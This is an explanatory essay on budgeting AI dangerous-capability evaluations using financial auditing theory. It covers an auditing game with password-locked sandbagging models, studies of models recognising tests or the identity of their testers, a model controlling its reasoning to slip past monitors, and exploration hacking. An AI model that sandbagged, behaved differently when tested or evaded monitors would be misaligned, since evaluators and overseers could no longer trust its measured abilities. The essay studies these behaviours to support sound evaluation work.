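In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues from AISI, Anthropic and the research nonprofit FAR.AI published the results of a game that tested whether evaluators could find models that hide abilities. A red team prepared five models, two that hid abilities and three that were honest. The red team could unlock the hidden abilities with a password, which proved that they existed. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were hiding something, and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, coding, graduate-level science, hacking puzzles and tic-tac-toe.

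The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models. The table shows the probability it gave, after each phase, that each model was hiding an ability.

| Model | Truth | After 160 hours | After 80 more hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hides abilities on many tests | 25% | 96% |
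| Oak | Hides only its hacking ability | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Guessing would have got two or three right on average. After the first phase, the team was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. The team probably exaggerated some of its estimates of how likely each model was to be hiding abilities, because it could only win by giving at least 90% to every hiding model and at most 50% to every honest one.

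Much of the blue team's difficulty came from the honest models. The red team had given two of them harmless quirks, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to see whether the blue team would mistake odd behavior for concealment. Yew was a small model that the red team had padded to look larger, so its ordinary mistakes seemed suspicious. An automated transcript reader flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% because it was so close to 50%.

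Changing the prompts didn't help either. Many prompts, including some unrelated to the task, raised honest models' scores at least as much as Cedar's. The most promising method in the first phase was the probe, a simple program that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Probe readings were elevated for Cedar on many tests, but double negatives also raised them, and the blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on the results.

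In the second phase, the blue team trained four of the five models, each on a single correct answer to a test question. This restored Cedar's full performance. The team ran out of time to train Yew or to try the method on the hacking puzzles, but later analysis showed that it would have raised Oak's score on the puzzles by about 35 percentage points. The password raised that score by only 13 points, so the gain from training would have overstated how much Oak was hiding.

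Training a model on one test did not reliably raise its score on another. Training Cedar on an example from the science questions raised its hacking score by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks did not raise its hacking score. Training both models to stop refusing harmful requests did not help.

Some honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, which is partly why the blue team kept suspecting it. On tic-tac-toe, most models scored almost perfectly after training because the computer opponent always played the same way, so they could copy the winning moves.

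These gains make training an unreliable way to detect sandbagging, but they matter less to an evaluator who mainly wants to know what a model can do. If one example raises an honest model's score by 10 points, the original elicitation was probably incomplete, and the higher score is the better estimate. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use training to remove possible sandbagging, because removing it is easier than detecting it. The evaluator still needs to check that the example hasn't given away the answers, as it did in tic-tac-toe.

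The game can't show how often evaluators would miss a hidden ability in practice. It involved one blue team and ten models, five of which were simpler ones used in a practice round. In that round, the blue team caught one of the two hiding models and raised no false alarms. Both hiding models in the main game came from the same Llama model, and all the tests had clear right answers.

Real sandbagging could be easier or harder to deal with. Cedar and Oak underperformed out of trained habit, so they left no reasoning about it for the blue team to read. But they did nothing to resist training, whereas a model with its own strategy might perform well whenever it seemed to be in training and keep failing elsewhere. If a developer used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, the model could fail so consistently that there was nothing to reward. Taylor and colleagues call this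 "exploration hacking".

### Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and others from real use, and asked which came from tests. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than that company's older ones. This method assumes that the models answer honestly. A model that sandbags could also pretend not to recognise tests, and Li and colleagues did not check for this.

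Evidence from inside the models avoids that problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six of the public-weight models it examined represent tests and real use differently in at least some layers. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behaviour tests, there were internal signs that the model was considering whether it was in a test. In 6.5% of the model's turns, only its internal activity suggested awareness, so an evaluator who relied on the written output would have missed it. In 0.8% of turns, only the written output suggested awareness.

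A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities that vary independently. The evidence on whether models do act on it is mixed. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* tested eight models on four benchmarks and found that their answers changed little when they wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. But models may be aware of a test without writing it down. *Measuring non verbalised eval awareness* notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to behave badly when researchers suppressed its internal signs of test awareness. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the size and direction of the effect in earlier experiments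 of this type varied between models.

Models can also respond to who is testing them. In August 2026, the research lab Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues. They gave Claude models the same tasks from 280 different users, ranging from ordinary Americans to famous AI researchers. With famous AI figures, the models were on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that they would act as they had said. They also put their chance of solving a hard problem 1.5 points lower and graded answers 0.11 points lower on a 10-point scale.

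A few people had a larger effect. When the user was identified as Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training at Anthropic, the models' confidence in their own actions fell by 5 points. Zhong and colleagues then tried her name on 24 models from six families. Of these, 22 were less confident than with ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. In the main experiment, the user's identity appeared in the written reasoning in less than 1% of trials.

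Zhong and colleagues asked the models to estimate their chance of solving problems but did not measure how many the models solved, so these results don't show that models hide abilities from well-known researchers. In a pilot, the tasks that showed no effect mostly had objective answers, which is mildly reassuring for tests with a clear right answer. Still, evaluators often use invented names and companies, and they could cheaply run part of a test under several identities to see whether the scores change.

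### Have models hidden abilities without being told to?

Models can deliberately underperform, or sandbag, when told to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that Astra could do so without alerting monitors designed to catch it. A monitor that sees only a model's actions can't tell deliberate failure from inability, so OpenAI also relies on the model's written reasoning. But Astra has much more control over that reasoning than earlier models did. OpenAI gave models instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time. Two earlier models did so far less often, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 1.7%.

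There is much less evidence of models doing this unprompted. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of tests up to late 2025. It found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but found no evidence yet of them trying to do so spontaneously, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). *Overview*, another summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, mentions one case of apparent sandbagging. OpenAI stresses that its findings come mostly from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol.

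There is good evidence that current models can hide abilities on request and often recognise tests, but not that they routinely hide dangerous abilities of their own accord. The lack of known cases is only partly reassuring, because successful sandbagging would look like ordinary failure. When Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage, the model's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence either way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

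### A floor under detection risk

In the $400,000 example, detection risk was exp(−*kx*), which approaches zero as spending rises. Now let *s* be the probability that a model with the capability hides it well enough to defeat every attempt in the test. Detection risk becomes

*s* + (1 − *s*) × exp(−*kx*).

The table shows this for cyberattack, where *k* is 0.02, with an invented *s* of 0.2.

| Spent on cyberattack | Detection risk if *s* = 0 | Detection risk if *s* = 0.2 |
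|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 37% | 49% |
| $105,000 | 12% | 30% |
| $210,000 | 1.5% | 21% |
| $420,000 | 0.02% | 20% |

The plan with the least expected loss spent $105,000 on cyberattack testing to reach a detection risk of 12%. With an *s* of 0.2, the real detection risk is 30%, and further testing cannot bring it below 20%. If the evaluator wants an audit risk of 9% and *p* is 0.6, detection risk has to be 15%, which is impossible with that value of *s*.

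A clean result is also weaker evidence if the model might be hiding what it can do. By Bayes' rule, a clean result would have lowered the probability of a cyberattack capability from 60% to 16% if concealment were ruled out, but lowers it only to 31% when concealment is possible. Even unlimited testing would leave the probability at 23%.

The rule for dividing the budget doesn't address this problem. If *s* is 0.2 for all four capabilities, an extra dollar of testing is worth 20% less everywhere, so the best division of the money stays the same. Expected loss rises from 2.18 to 3.67, and 1.92 of that would remain no matter how many trials the evaluator ran. If *s* is 0.5 for cyberattack and zero for the rest, the rule cuts cyberattack spending from $105,000 to about $77,000, even though this is the one capability the model might be hiding. This happens because the rule moves money to where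 trials work best and doesn't include other kinds of test as an option.

### When the risks rise together

A more capable model is more likely to have a dangerous ability and may also be better at hiding it, so inherent risk and detection risk can rise together. Suppose an evaluator thinks a new model is equally likely to be a small or a large improvement on the last one. With a small improvement, the model has a 30% chance of having the capability and, if it does, a 5% chance of hiding it from every test. With a large one, the chances are 90% and 35% (all these figures are invented). The chance of a hidden capability is then 1.5% in the first case and 31.5% in the second, which average to 16.5%. Multiplying the average chances, 60% and 20%, would understate the risk at 12%.

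The evaluator mistakenly averaged *s* over all the models they might be facing. The formula uses *s* for models that have the capability, most of which are large improvements, so the correct value here is 27.5%.

There is some evidence that more capable models are better at hiding what they can do. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told models to aim for particular scores on a general-knowledge test. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions sandbagged more readily. However, the experiment partly measures obedience, and a model that can hide an ability well may not be inclined to. If developers make models more trustworthy faster than the models get better at hiding, *s* could fall as capability rises. Evaluators can measure how well a model hides its abilities by telling it to sandbag, but they have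 no comparable test of how willing it is to hide them.

Concealment can also make several safeguards fail at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. In the earlier example of a model that might break into a network, the control was the developer's own testing. Inherent risk was 60%, control risk 50% and detection risk 10%, for an audit risk of 3%. If there is a 20% chance that the model hides the ability from everyone, and the 50% and 10% apply only when it isn't hiding, the audit risk rises to 0.6 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1), or about 14%. Multiplying the three original figures understates the risk because a model that has fooled its developer is more likely to fool an outside evaluator too.

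The same cause can affect tests of different capabilities. Suppose a model has all four capabilities in the budget example, each with a 20% chance of being hidden. If these chances are independent, the model will hide all four only 0.16% of the time. If a general tendency to underperform in tests causes all the hiding, the model will hide all four 20% of the time. The expected loss is the same in both cases, so an evaluator who looks only at that number won't notice that missing all four is over 100 times as likely in the second. Oak shows that a model can hide just one capability, so a real model could fall anywhere between these two cases.

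### Which spending lowers *s*?

More runs, longer runs and more tasks of the same kind only add trials. A better scaffold or a larger token budget can bring out an ability that the model is trying to use, but neither changes what leads it to hide one. Different prompts may help a little, but they were unreliable in the auditing game.

Lowering *s* can be worth a large share of the budget. If *s* is 0.2 for every capability, lowering it to 0.1 would be worth up to about $95,000 of the $400,000, even though that leaves only $305,000 for trials. If the reduction cost $60,000, the expected loss would fall from 3.67 to 3.36.

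Training on correct demonstrations has the best evidence. It worked on both models that hid capabilities in the auditing game, but two successes out of two only rule out a failure rate above 78%, at a 5% risk of error. Because of cases like Oak, the evaluator should train separately for each capability. An outside evaluator must also get the developer's permission to train the model or ask the developer to do it. Someone has to write the demonstrations, which is manageable for a hacking puzzle but may be impossible for open-ended research.

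Access to the model's reasoning and internal activity can also help, mainly because neither depends on the model's score. However, Astra's reasoning is already less informative than its predecessor's, and probes of its internal activity raise false alarms. A model would have to control its answers, its reasoning and its internal activity to defeat all three methods. The evaluator should check that each method can catch known cases of concealment before paying for it.

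*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) looks at a much cheaper check, borrowed from psychologists who test whether patients are faking memory problems. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who guesses will get about 25 right and score 12 or lower only about once in 1,000 tries. A score that low suggests the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. But when told to underperform, the small models in the study tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A model that imitates a weaker one, as Cedar did, would also pass this check.

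Evaluators can also pay for tests that look more like real use, which should help against a model that underperforms only when it recognises a test. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own staff's coding tasks with Astra, and the model's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of them, far less often than in Apollo's tests. The settings differed too much for an exact comparison, and OpenAI was looking for misbehaviour, not hidden abilities. More realistic tests would not help against a model trained to fail at a particular kind of task wherever it appears.

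The closest equivalent to the January payment is a record of what the model does outside tests. Developers often use a new model internally before release, and an evaluator could search those logs for work much harder than its test scores suggest it can do. If a model fails every exploit-writing task in the test but later helps an engineer fix a subtle security flaw, the evaluator should investigate before accepting the test result. These logs are most useful for coding and AI research, which staff do every day. They are least useful for biological weapons, because nobody should be asking the model for help with them.

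## Does testing the riskiest areas hardest leave the others exposed?

An audit plan that concentrates testing where risk is highest treats the risks as fixed. This is reasonable for mistakes, because a clerk who mistypes a price does so whether or not an auditor will check the invoice. But a manager committing fraud who knows that the auditor will concentrate on inventory can put the false entry somewhere else. Dassiou and Glycopantis (2019), in *The importance of reputation in the auditing of companies*, accept that an audit won't change how often honest mistakes happen, but call it naive to assume the same about fraud. A low-risk area may therefore become riskier once people expect the auditor to neglect it.

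### A game between auditor and company

In 1985, Fellingham and Newman analysed an audit as a game in which each side anticipates the other. Cook (1996), in *Signalling Game Models of the Auditing Process*, describes it as the first such model of the interaction between auditor and manager. In the model, the company chooses high or low effort for its internal controls, and low effort makes errors in the accounts more likely. The auditor decides whether to pay to find out how much effort the company made, then either signs a clean opinion or issues a qualified one, which warns readers of a problem.

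The costs below are invented. The accounts are wrong 10% of the time if the company makes a high effort and 60% of the time if it makes a low effort. High effort costs the company 10, and a qualified opinion costs it 70 if the accounts are wrong and 20 if they are right. Checking costs the auditor 10, a clean opinion on wrong accounts costs it 100, and a qualified opinion on correct accounts costs it 50. An auditor who checks gives a clean opinion if effort was high and a qualified opinion if it was low. Each cell gives the average cost to the company, then to the auditor.

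| Auditor's choice | High effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sign without checking | 10, 10 | 0, 60 |
| Check, then decide | 10, 20 | 50, 30 |
| Qualify without checking | 35, 45 | 50, 20 |

No pair of fixed choices by the auditor and the company is stable. If the auditor always signs without checking, the company saves money by putting in low effort. The auditor then does best to qualify every opinion, which makes high effort worthwhile for the company. Once effort is high, the auditor can go back to signing without checking.

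The game has only a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random. Let *q* be the probability that the company makes low effort. Signing without checking costs the auditor 10 + 50*q* on average, and checking costs 20 + 10*q*. These are equal when *q* is 25%. Let *r* be the probability that the auditor checks. High effort costs the company 10 whether or not the auditor checks, while low effort costs 50*r* on average, so the two are equal when *r* is 20%. These values are an equilibrium because neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour.

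Each side's behaviour depends on the other side's costs. If a regulator doubles the company's cost of getting caught from 50 to 100, the company still makes low effort 25% of the time, but the auditor checks only 10% of the time, and the chance of a clean opinion on wrong accounts rises from 19.5% to 21%. Halving the auditor's cost of checking instead cuts low effort to 12.5% and the chance of a wrong clean opinion to about 15%. An auditor in this game can't estimate inherent risk first and choose the tests afterwards, because the company's effort depends on the tests it expects.

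Later models added fraud. In Cook's model, the auditor must look for both honest errors and fraud with the same resources. Making in-depth tests cheaper reduces fraud, but making routine tests cheaper can increase it, and measures that catch more errors may let more fraud through. Cook also describes work by Shibano, who split the audit risk formula into one for errors and one for deliberate misstatements, each with its own inherent, control and detection risks.

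Laboratory experiments have only partly supported the predictions of Fellingham and Newman's game. People playing the auditor came closest to the predictions when the costs implied a mixed equilibrium. But a significant proportion of choices on both sides did not match them, often because the auditor and the company cooperated, which left both better off than at equilibrium. Behaviour also depended on how many rounds they played. Cook mentions that in an experiment by Matsumura and Tucker, a higher audit fee led auditors to test more in early rounds and less in later ones, although in theory the fee should have made no difference.

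### Do auditors neglect the accounts they think are safe?

*Risk-Based Auditing, Strategic Prompts, and Auditor Sensitivity to the Strategic Risk* (Bowlin, 2011) tested this with a laboratory game in which some accounts had a high risk of honest error and others had a low risk. Participants playing auditors divided limited resources among the accounts, and participants playing managers could deliberately misstate any account.

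The auditors concentrated on the accounts with a high risk of error, and the managers took advantage of this and overrode the low-risk accounts more often. Bowlin asked some of the auditors to predict what the managers expected them to do and how the managers would respond. According to Bowlin's dissertation, *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?*, this prompt led auditors to use more resources overall, and almost all of the increase went to the low-risk accounts. Giving auditors more resources to begin with did not change the effect of the prompt, so the neglect of these accounts didn't come only from a tight budget.

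Differences in error risk seem to distract auditors from managers' incentives. In another experiment, *Contrast Effects and Auditor Sensitivity to the Strategic Risk of Fraud*, auditors paid little attention to these incentives when the accounts differed in error risk. When the accounts were equally prone to error, auditors did respond to the incentives, but they worked harder when managers faced large penalties for misreporting, whereas game theory predicts less testing, as in the example above. *Does Intent Modify Risk-Based Auditing?* (Kachelmeier, Majors and Williamson, 2014) also found that people in an audit-like role matched their effort to the risk less closely when the risk came from someone's deliberate actions than when the same risk was unintentional.

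A company can also steer its auditors away from an error. In *Managing Audits to Manage Earnings*, Luippold (2009) gave auditors financial statements containing a deliberate error that let the company meet its earnings target. Some auditors also received a statement from management pointing to risks in other accounts. If those accounts contained no errors, the auditors were unlikely to find the deliberate error elsewhere, apparently because the clean accounts reassured them. But if management had planted easy errors there as a distraction, the auditors were more accurate than in any other condition, apparently because the planted errors made them suspicious. A developer that encourages evaluators to spend their week on a capability the model lacks could similarly cause them to miss problems elsewhere, even if it means well.

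Auditors react similarly to inspectors. The PCAOB chooses which audits to inspect mainly by risk. Bhaskar, in *How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior?*, had participants audit two clients, one riskier than the other, over 20 periods. Some participants faced inspections that were more likely to cover the riskier client. Inspections increased their effort for that client but not for the safer one. They also issued a clean report for the safer client after strong evidence of a material misstatement more often than participants without inspections did, although the most profitable choices were the same for both groups. A further study suggested that this happens only when auditors' resources are tight.

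The American Accounting Association's *The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions* summarises a separate experiment with 182 experienced auditors. The auditors moved hours towards accounts they thought inspectors would examine and away from others, even when the risk of misstatement had not changed.

This matters when evaluators give credit for a developer's own tests. If the developer's staff expect outsiders to examine their cyberattack and biology tests, they may put most of their effort there and test persuasion carelessly. Control risk would then be highest in the areas that the outside evaluator also plans to test lightly. An evaluator who finds the developer's cyber tests good shouldn't assume that the persuasion tests are equally good.

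### How auditing standards respond

Wilks and Zimbelman (2004), in *Using Game Theory and Strategic Reasoning Concepts to Prevent and Detect Fraud*, proposed changes to auditing standards meant to encourage auditors to think about how a dishonest manager would react. They concentrated on how auditors assess fraud risk, plan the audit and carry out the plan.

US standards now require auditors to assess the risk of fraud specifically. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a 2022 statement by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reminds auditors to set aside any earlier belief that managers are honest. They must ask how managers could commit fraud and hide it, and they start by presuming that a company may have overstated its revenue. The statement warns against focusing on errors and overlooking fraud. It also tells auditors not to respond to a fraud risk only by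 taking larger samples, since they may need a different kind of test.

The PCAOB also requires auditors to make some of their procedures unpredictable from year to year. An auditor might test an account that would normally be too small or too safe to test, arrive at a warehouse unannounced, or select items below the usual size. The PCAOB has likewise chosen some of the audits it inspects at random. Bhaskar suggests that random selection could reduce the neglect of safer clients, but could also make auditors more anxious and their decisions worse, because they would no longer know how to manage the risk of an inspection.

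Unpredictable audits can deter fraud as well as detect it. The University of Alabama's *Auditors can prevent fraud just by tipping their hand* describes a study in which managers were less likely to commit fraud if they heard that their auditors tried to anticipate managers' behaviour. This required no extra testing. However, the managers who still committed fraud put more effort into concealing it, which would have made it harder to detect.

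### Planning for the worst case

An evaluator worried about a reaction to the plan can assume the danger will appear wherever the plan is weakest. In the $400,000 example, the loss from a missed capability is *w* × exp(−*kx*), its harm weight times the detection risk, and the evaluator sets spending to minimize the largest of the four losses.

If one capability has a larger loss than the others, the evaluator can improve the plan by moving money to it. The best plan therefore makes the loss equal for every capability that receives money. If *v* is that common loss,

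*x* = (1/*k*) × ln(*w*/*v*).

With a budget of $400,000, *v* is 1.67. The table compares this plan with the earlier ones, with spending in thousands of dollars.

| Plan | Cyberattack | Biology | AI research | Persuasion | Worst loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| Equal audit risk | 94 | 119 | 148 | 39 | 3.04 | 2.28 |
| Least expected loss | 105 | 142 | 148 | 5 | 2.43 | 2.18 |
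| Least worst-case loss | 55 | 179 | 157 | 9 | 1.67 | 2.50 |

The expected loss adds up the losses from all four capabilities, while the worst loss assumes that the model has just one, in the area where missing it would do the most harm.

Biology is the weak point in the first three plans. It has the highest harm weight, but its tests are expensive and the evaluator thought the model was only 30% likely to have the capability. The worst-case plan moves about $50,000 out of cyberattack testing, most of it to biology. This raises the detection risk for cyberattack from 12% to 33% and lowers it for biology from 24% to 17%.

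The probabilities *p* no longer appear in the calculation. In the expected loss, *p* gives more weight to the capabilities that the model probably has. But an opponent who has seen the plan will choose the area with the largest remaining loss, whatever the evaluator believed beforehand. That choice depends only on how much harm a miss would do and how well the evaluator has tested the area, so *w*, *k* and *x* stay in the formula.

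A plan for the worst case can still test some areas much less than others. Persuasion gets only $9,000, because missing an ability to persuade would cause a loss of 2 even with no testing. With a harm weight of 4 instead, persuasion would get $38,000 and the worst loss would be 1.87. The plan protects against wrong probabilities but not wrong harm weights, so an evaluator who is unsure of a weight should use the highest value they find plausible.

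### When should an evaluator choose at random?

Sometimes the money can't usefully be divided. Suppose biology and AI research both need a deep test, but the evaluator can afford only one. Splitting the money would put both tests below the minimum informative budget, so neither would reveal anything. If the evaluator always tests biology, anyone who knows this can count on AI research going untested. If the evaluator tosses a coin to choose the area, and the test catches 90% of real capabilities, the evaluator has a 45% chance of catching a given capability, whichever area it is in.

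The evaluator can do better than the coin flip by taking harm into account. With harm weights of 10 for biology and 8 for AI research, the best plan is to test biology 57% of the time and AI research 43%. The expected loss is then about 4.9 whichever area has the capability. The worst-case loss would be 8 if the evaluator always tested biology and 10 if it always tested AI research.

When smaller tests work, spreading the money across areas is better than choosing one at random. Suppose an evaluator has $200,000 for two areas where *k* is 0.01. Spending $100,000 on each leaves a detection risk of 37% in both. Spending it all on one area chosen at random leaves 14% in that area and 100% in the other, an average of 57%. Splitting the money works better because the first dollars spent in an area reduce its detection risk the most. Random selection helps only when a test has a high minimum cost,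 as many agent tests and human trials do.

Drawing lots also works only if the choice stays secret until the other side can no longer react to it. Once the evaluator has drawn biology and finished the test, AI research is untested, and the evaluator has to report that. If nobody will react, drawing lots has no advantage, because the evaluator can do at least as well by testing the area where the expected harm is greater. Cook makes the same point about decision theory, in which a mixed strategy is never better than the best fixed one.

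### Who reacts to an evaluation plan?

A company's managers can decide which account to falsify, but a developer has much less control over where its model's abilities lie. Training on code may improve a model at both programming and hacking, whatever the developer intended. But a developer can prepare for tests it knows about. It might train the model to fail a published set of hacking tasks, or remove only the facts that a biology question set covers, while leaving related abilities intact. This can happen without dishonesty if staff fix whatever the standard tests reveal and then treat the improved scores as evidence that the danger has gone.

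Surprise works well against this kind of preparation. The evaluator can write new tasks, keep them private until after the test, and choose some areas at the last minute. It can also randomize the language, tools and computing budget. Suppose a developer has suppressed an ability in most of the earlier example's 960 combinations of capability, tools, language and budget, but missed 5%. If the evaluator tests 60 combinations at random, there is about a 96% chance of including at least one the developer missed, although the model still has to succeed when tested there. A developer that knew the 60 combinations in advance could prepare for all of them.

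Evaluators have more trouble than auditors keeping their tests a surprise, because the developer controls access to the model. An evaluator who asks for a version that doesn't refuse biology questions reveals that biology may be tested. Asking for the same access in every area, even those that may get no deep test, is safer. Unpredictable testing also makes it harder to book specialists. If there is a 43% chance of testing AI research and a 57% chance of testing biology, experts in both have to be available, and the evaluator may have to pay some of them for work they never do.

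Unpredictable tests are also of little use if the evaluator would rather not report the results. In Dassiou and Glycopantis's game, a client who commits fraud can bribe the auditor. If the bribe is worth more to the auditor than the reputation gained by exposing the fraud, the only credible outcome is fraud and an accepted bribe. Evaluators who depend on developers for contracts and access may face a milder version of this conflict, even without bribes. Anastasopoulos and Asteriou (2019), in *Optimal Auditing under Learning and Sympathy*, model an auditor who gets better at finding fraud the longer they stay with a client, but also grows closer to the client and less likely to report it. They conclude that the client should eventually get a new auditor. The same might apply to evaluators who work inside a developer for years, although replacing them too soon would lose what they have learned.

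Choosing at random between testing hacking and biology doesn't help against a model that hides its abilities whenever it recognises a test, because the model can do this in whichever area the evaluator chooses. If a surprise hacking task looks like a test, the model can fail it just as it would fail a published one. New tasks help if the model recognises only specific benchmarks it saw in training, but not if it notices more general signs, such as an invented company name or an unusually tidy set of files.

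Moving money between areas doesn't solve this either. If each capability has a 20% chance of being hidden from every test, the lowest worst-case loss that any plan can achieve on this budget rises from 1.67 to about 3.0. More testing could not bring it below 2.0, which is a fifth of the harm weight for biology. The evaluator would do better to spend money on making concealment less likely.

### The cost of caution

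If nobody reacts and the evaluator's probabilities are right, the worst-case plan has an expected loss of 2.50, compared with 2.18 for the best plan. An evaluator who minimised expected loss could reach 2.50 with about $359,000, so planning for the worst case is like giving up $41,000 of the budget. The worst-case plan also does worse than the equal audit risk plan, but better than the equal split.

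That $41,000 buys some protection against the evaluator's honest mistakes as well as against opponents. The worst-case plan leaves the same loss for every capability, so its expected loss depends only on the sum of the four probabilities. Suppose the evaluator had swapped the probabilities for cyberattack and biology, which were really 30% and 60% respectively. The worst-case plan would still have an expected loss of 2.50, but the plan meant to minimise expected loss would have one of 2.73.

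An evaluator can get much of this protection with a smaller increase in expected loss by setting a limit on the worst loss and minimising the expected loss within it. With a limit of 2.0, the best plan spends about $100,000 on cyberattack, $161,000 on biology, $139,000 on AI research and nothing on persuasion. Its expected loss is 2.20, only 1% above the minimum, and it achieves more than half of the possible reduction in the worst loss. The last part of that reduction adds the most to the expected loss, and is easiest to justify when a developer has seen the plan and has time to prepare for it.

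## What can an evaluator conclude after limited testing?

Under any plan, an evaluator will test some capabilities thoroughly, some lightly and some not at all. If the evaluator reports only "no dangerous capabilities found", readers can't tell which are which. Financial auditors have standard wording for these differences, because they also do some work in less depth and sometimes can't get the evidence they need.

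### How auditors word their conclusions

An audit of a company's annual accounts gives reasonable assurance, which means high confidence but not a guarantee. The auditor states directly that the accounts are fair in all material respects. A review, which companies often use for quarterly accounts, gives only limited assurance. The accountant mainly questions managers and compares figures, then reports finding nothing to suggest a material error.

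Sometimes an auditor can't get enough evidence. If the gap could be material but affects only part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for" that part. This might happen if a fire destroyed one warehouse's records. If the gap could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor issues a disclaimer, which gives no opinion. A disclaimer doesn't mean the accounts are wrong. An auditor with evidence that they are badly wrong gives an adverse opinion instead.

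An AI evaluator could use the same categories. The examples below are invented.

| Conclusion | When it fits | How it might read |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | Deep tests, including checks for concealment | "In our opinion, the model cannot break into a defended company network." |
| Limited assurance | Light tests, or no checks for concealment | "We found no sign that the model can break into a defended company network." |
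| Qualified | Deep tests with one clear gap | "Except for attacks on industrial equipment, which we could not test, the model cannot break into a defended company network." |
| Disclaimer | Too little evidence to judge | "We could not turn off the model's refusals, so we give no conclusion on its hacking ability." |

These sentences are too short to stand alone. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want every report to give its scope, exclusions, level of assurance and reasoning. They also want conclusions to expire when the assumptions behind them stop holding, which can happen within days or weeks. A fuller statement might read:

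> From 2 to 20 November 2026, we tested whether release 4.1 of the model could break into a defended company network. With its refusals turned off, the model made one attempt at each of 60 tasks drawn at random from a pool of 500, using up to 50 million tokens per attempt. It completed none. A model able to complete 5% of such tasks would have had about a 5% chance of failing all 60. We did not test attacks on industrial equipment, tasks in languages other than English, or versions with further training, and we did not check whether the model was hiding its abilities. We give limited assurance that the model lacks this ability. This conclusion expires on 20 February 2027, or sooner if the developer changes the model or gives it new tools.

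When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw an adverse inference. A financial auditor would usually issue a disclaimer of opinion instead, which leaves that inference to the reader.

### What the $400,000 budget can support

In the earlier budget example, the plan with the lowest expected loss leaves these probabilities if no test finds a problem and the model isn't hiding anything.

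| Capability | Before testing | After a clean test | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 60% | 16% | Limited assurance |
| Biology | 30% | 9% | Limited assurance |
| AI research | 40% | 13% | Limited assurance |
| Persuasion | 20% | 19% | Disclaimer |

Auditors don't attach a fixed probability to reasonable assurance. If we take it to mean at most a 5% chance that a capability is present, the evaluator would need about $709,000 to reach reasonable assurance for all four capabilities. If each capability had a 20% chance of being hidden from every test, no amount of testing would be enough for the first three.

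Aiming for firmer opinions on fewer capabilities can leave more danger undetected. About $377,000 would buy reasonable assurance on cyberattack and biology. But even with the remaining $23,000 spent on AI research, the expected loss would be 3.42 instead of 2.18, which is worse than an equal split.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which apply to a whole company's safety and security as well as to its models. Their cost estimates are very rough.

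| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an interface, some internal documents | Private capability tests, limited red-teaming, a few interviews | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training logs, safety records, staff in several teams | Repeating the company's own tests, longer red-teaming, checks for sandbagging | $1 million or more |
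| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and decisions | Continuous monitoring, tracking of all computing use | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The above, plus hardware and tamper-evident logs | Unannounced inspections, hardware checks, several independent teams | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ most in how far the auditor trusts the company. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and can catch carelessness or cherry-picked results, but probably not deliberate fraud. An AAL-3 auditor should catch most concealment, including large training runs that the company hasn't disclosed. Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out material deception by a company with ample resources and a strong motive to cheat.

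Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they judged AAL-1 achievable and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be ready in 2027 if investment began soon.

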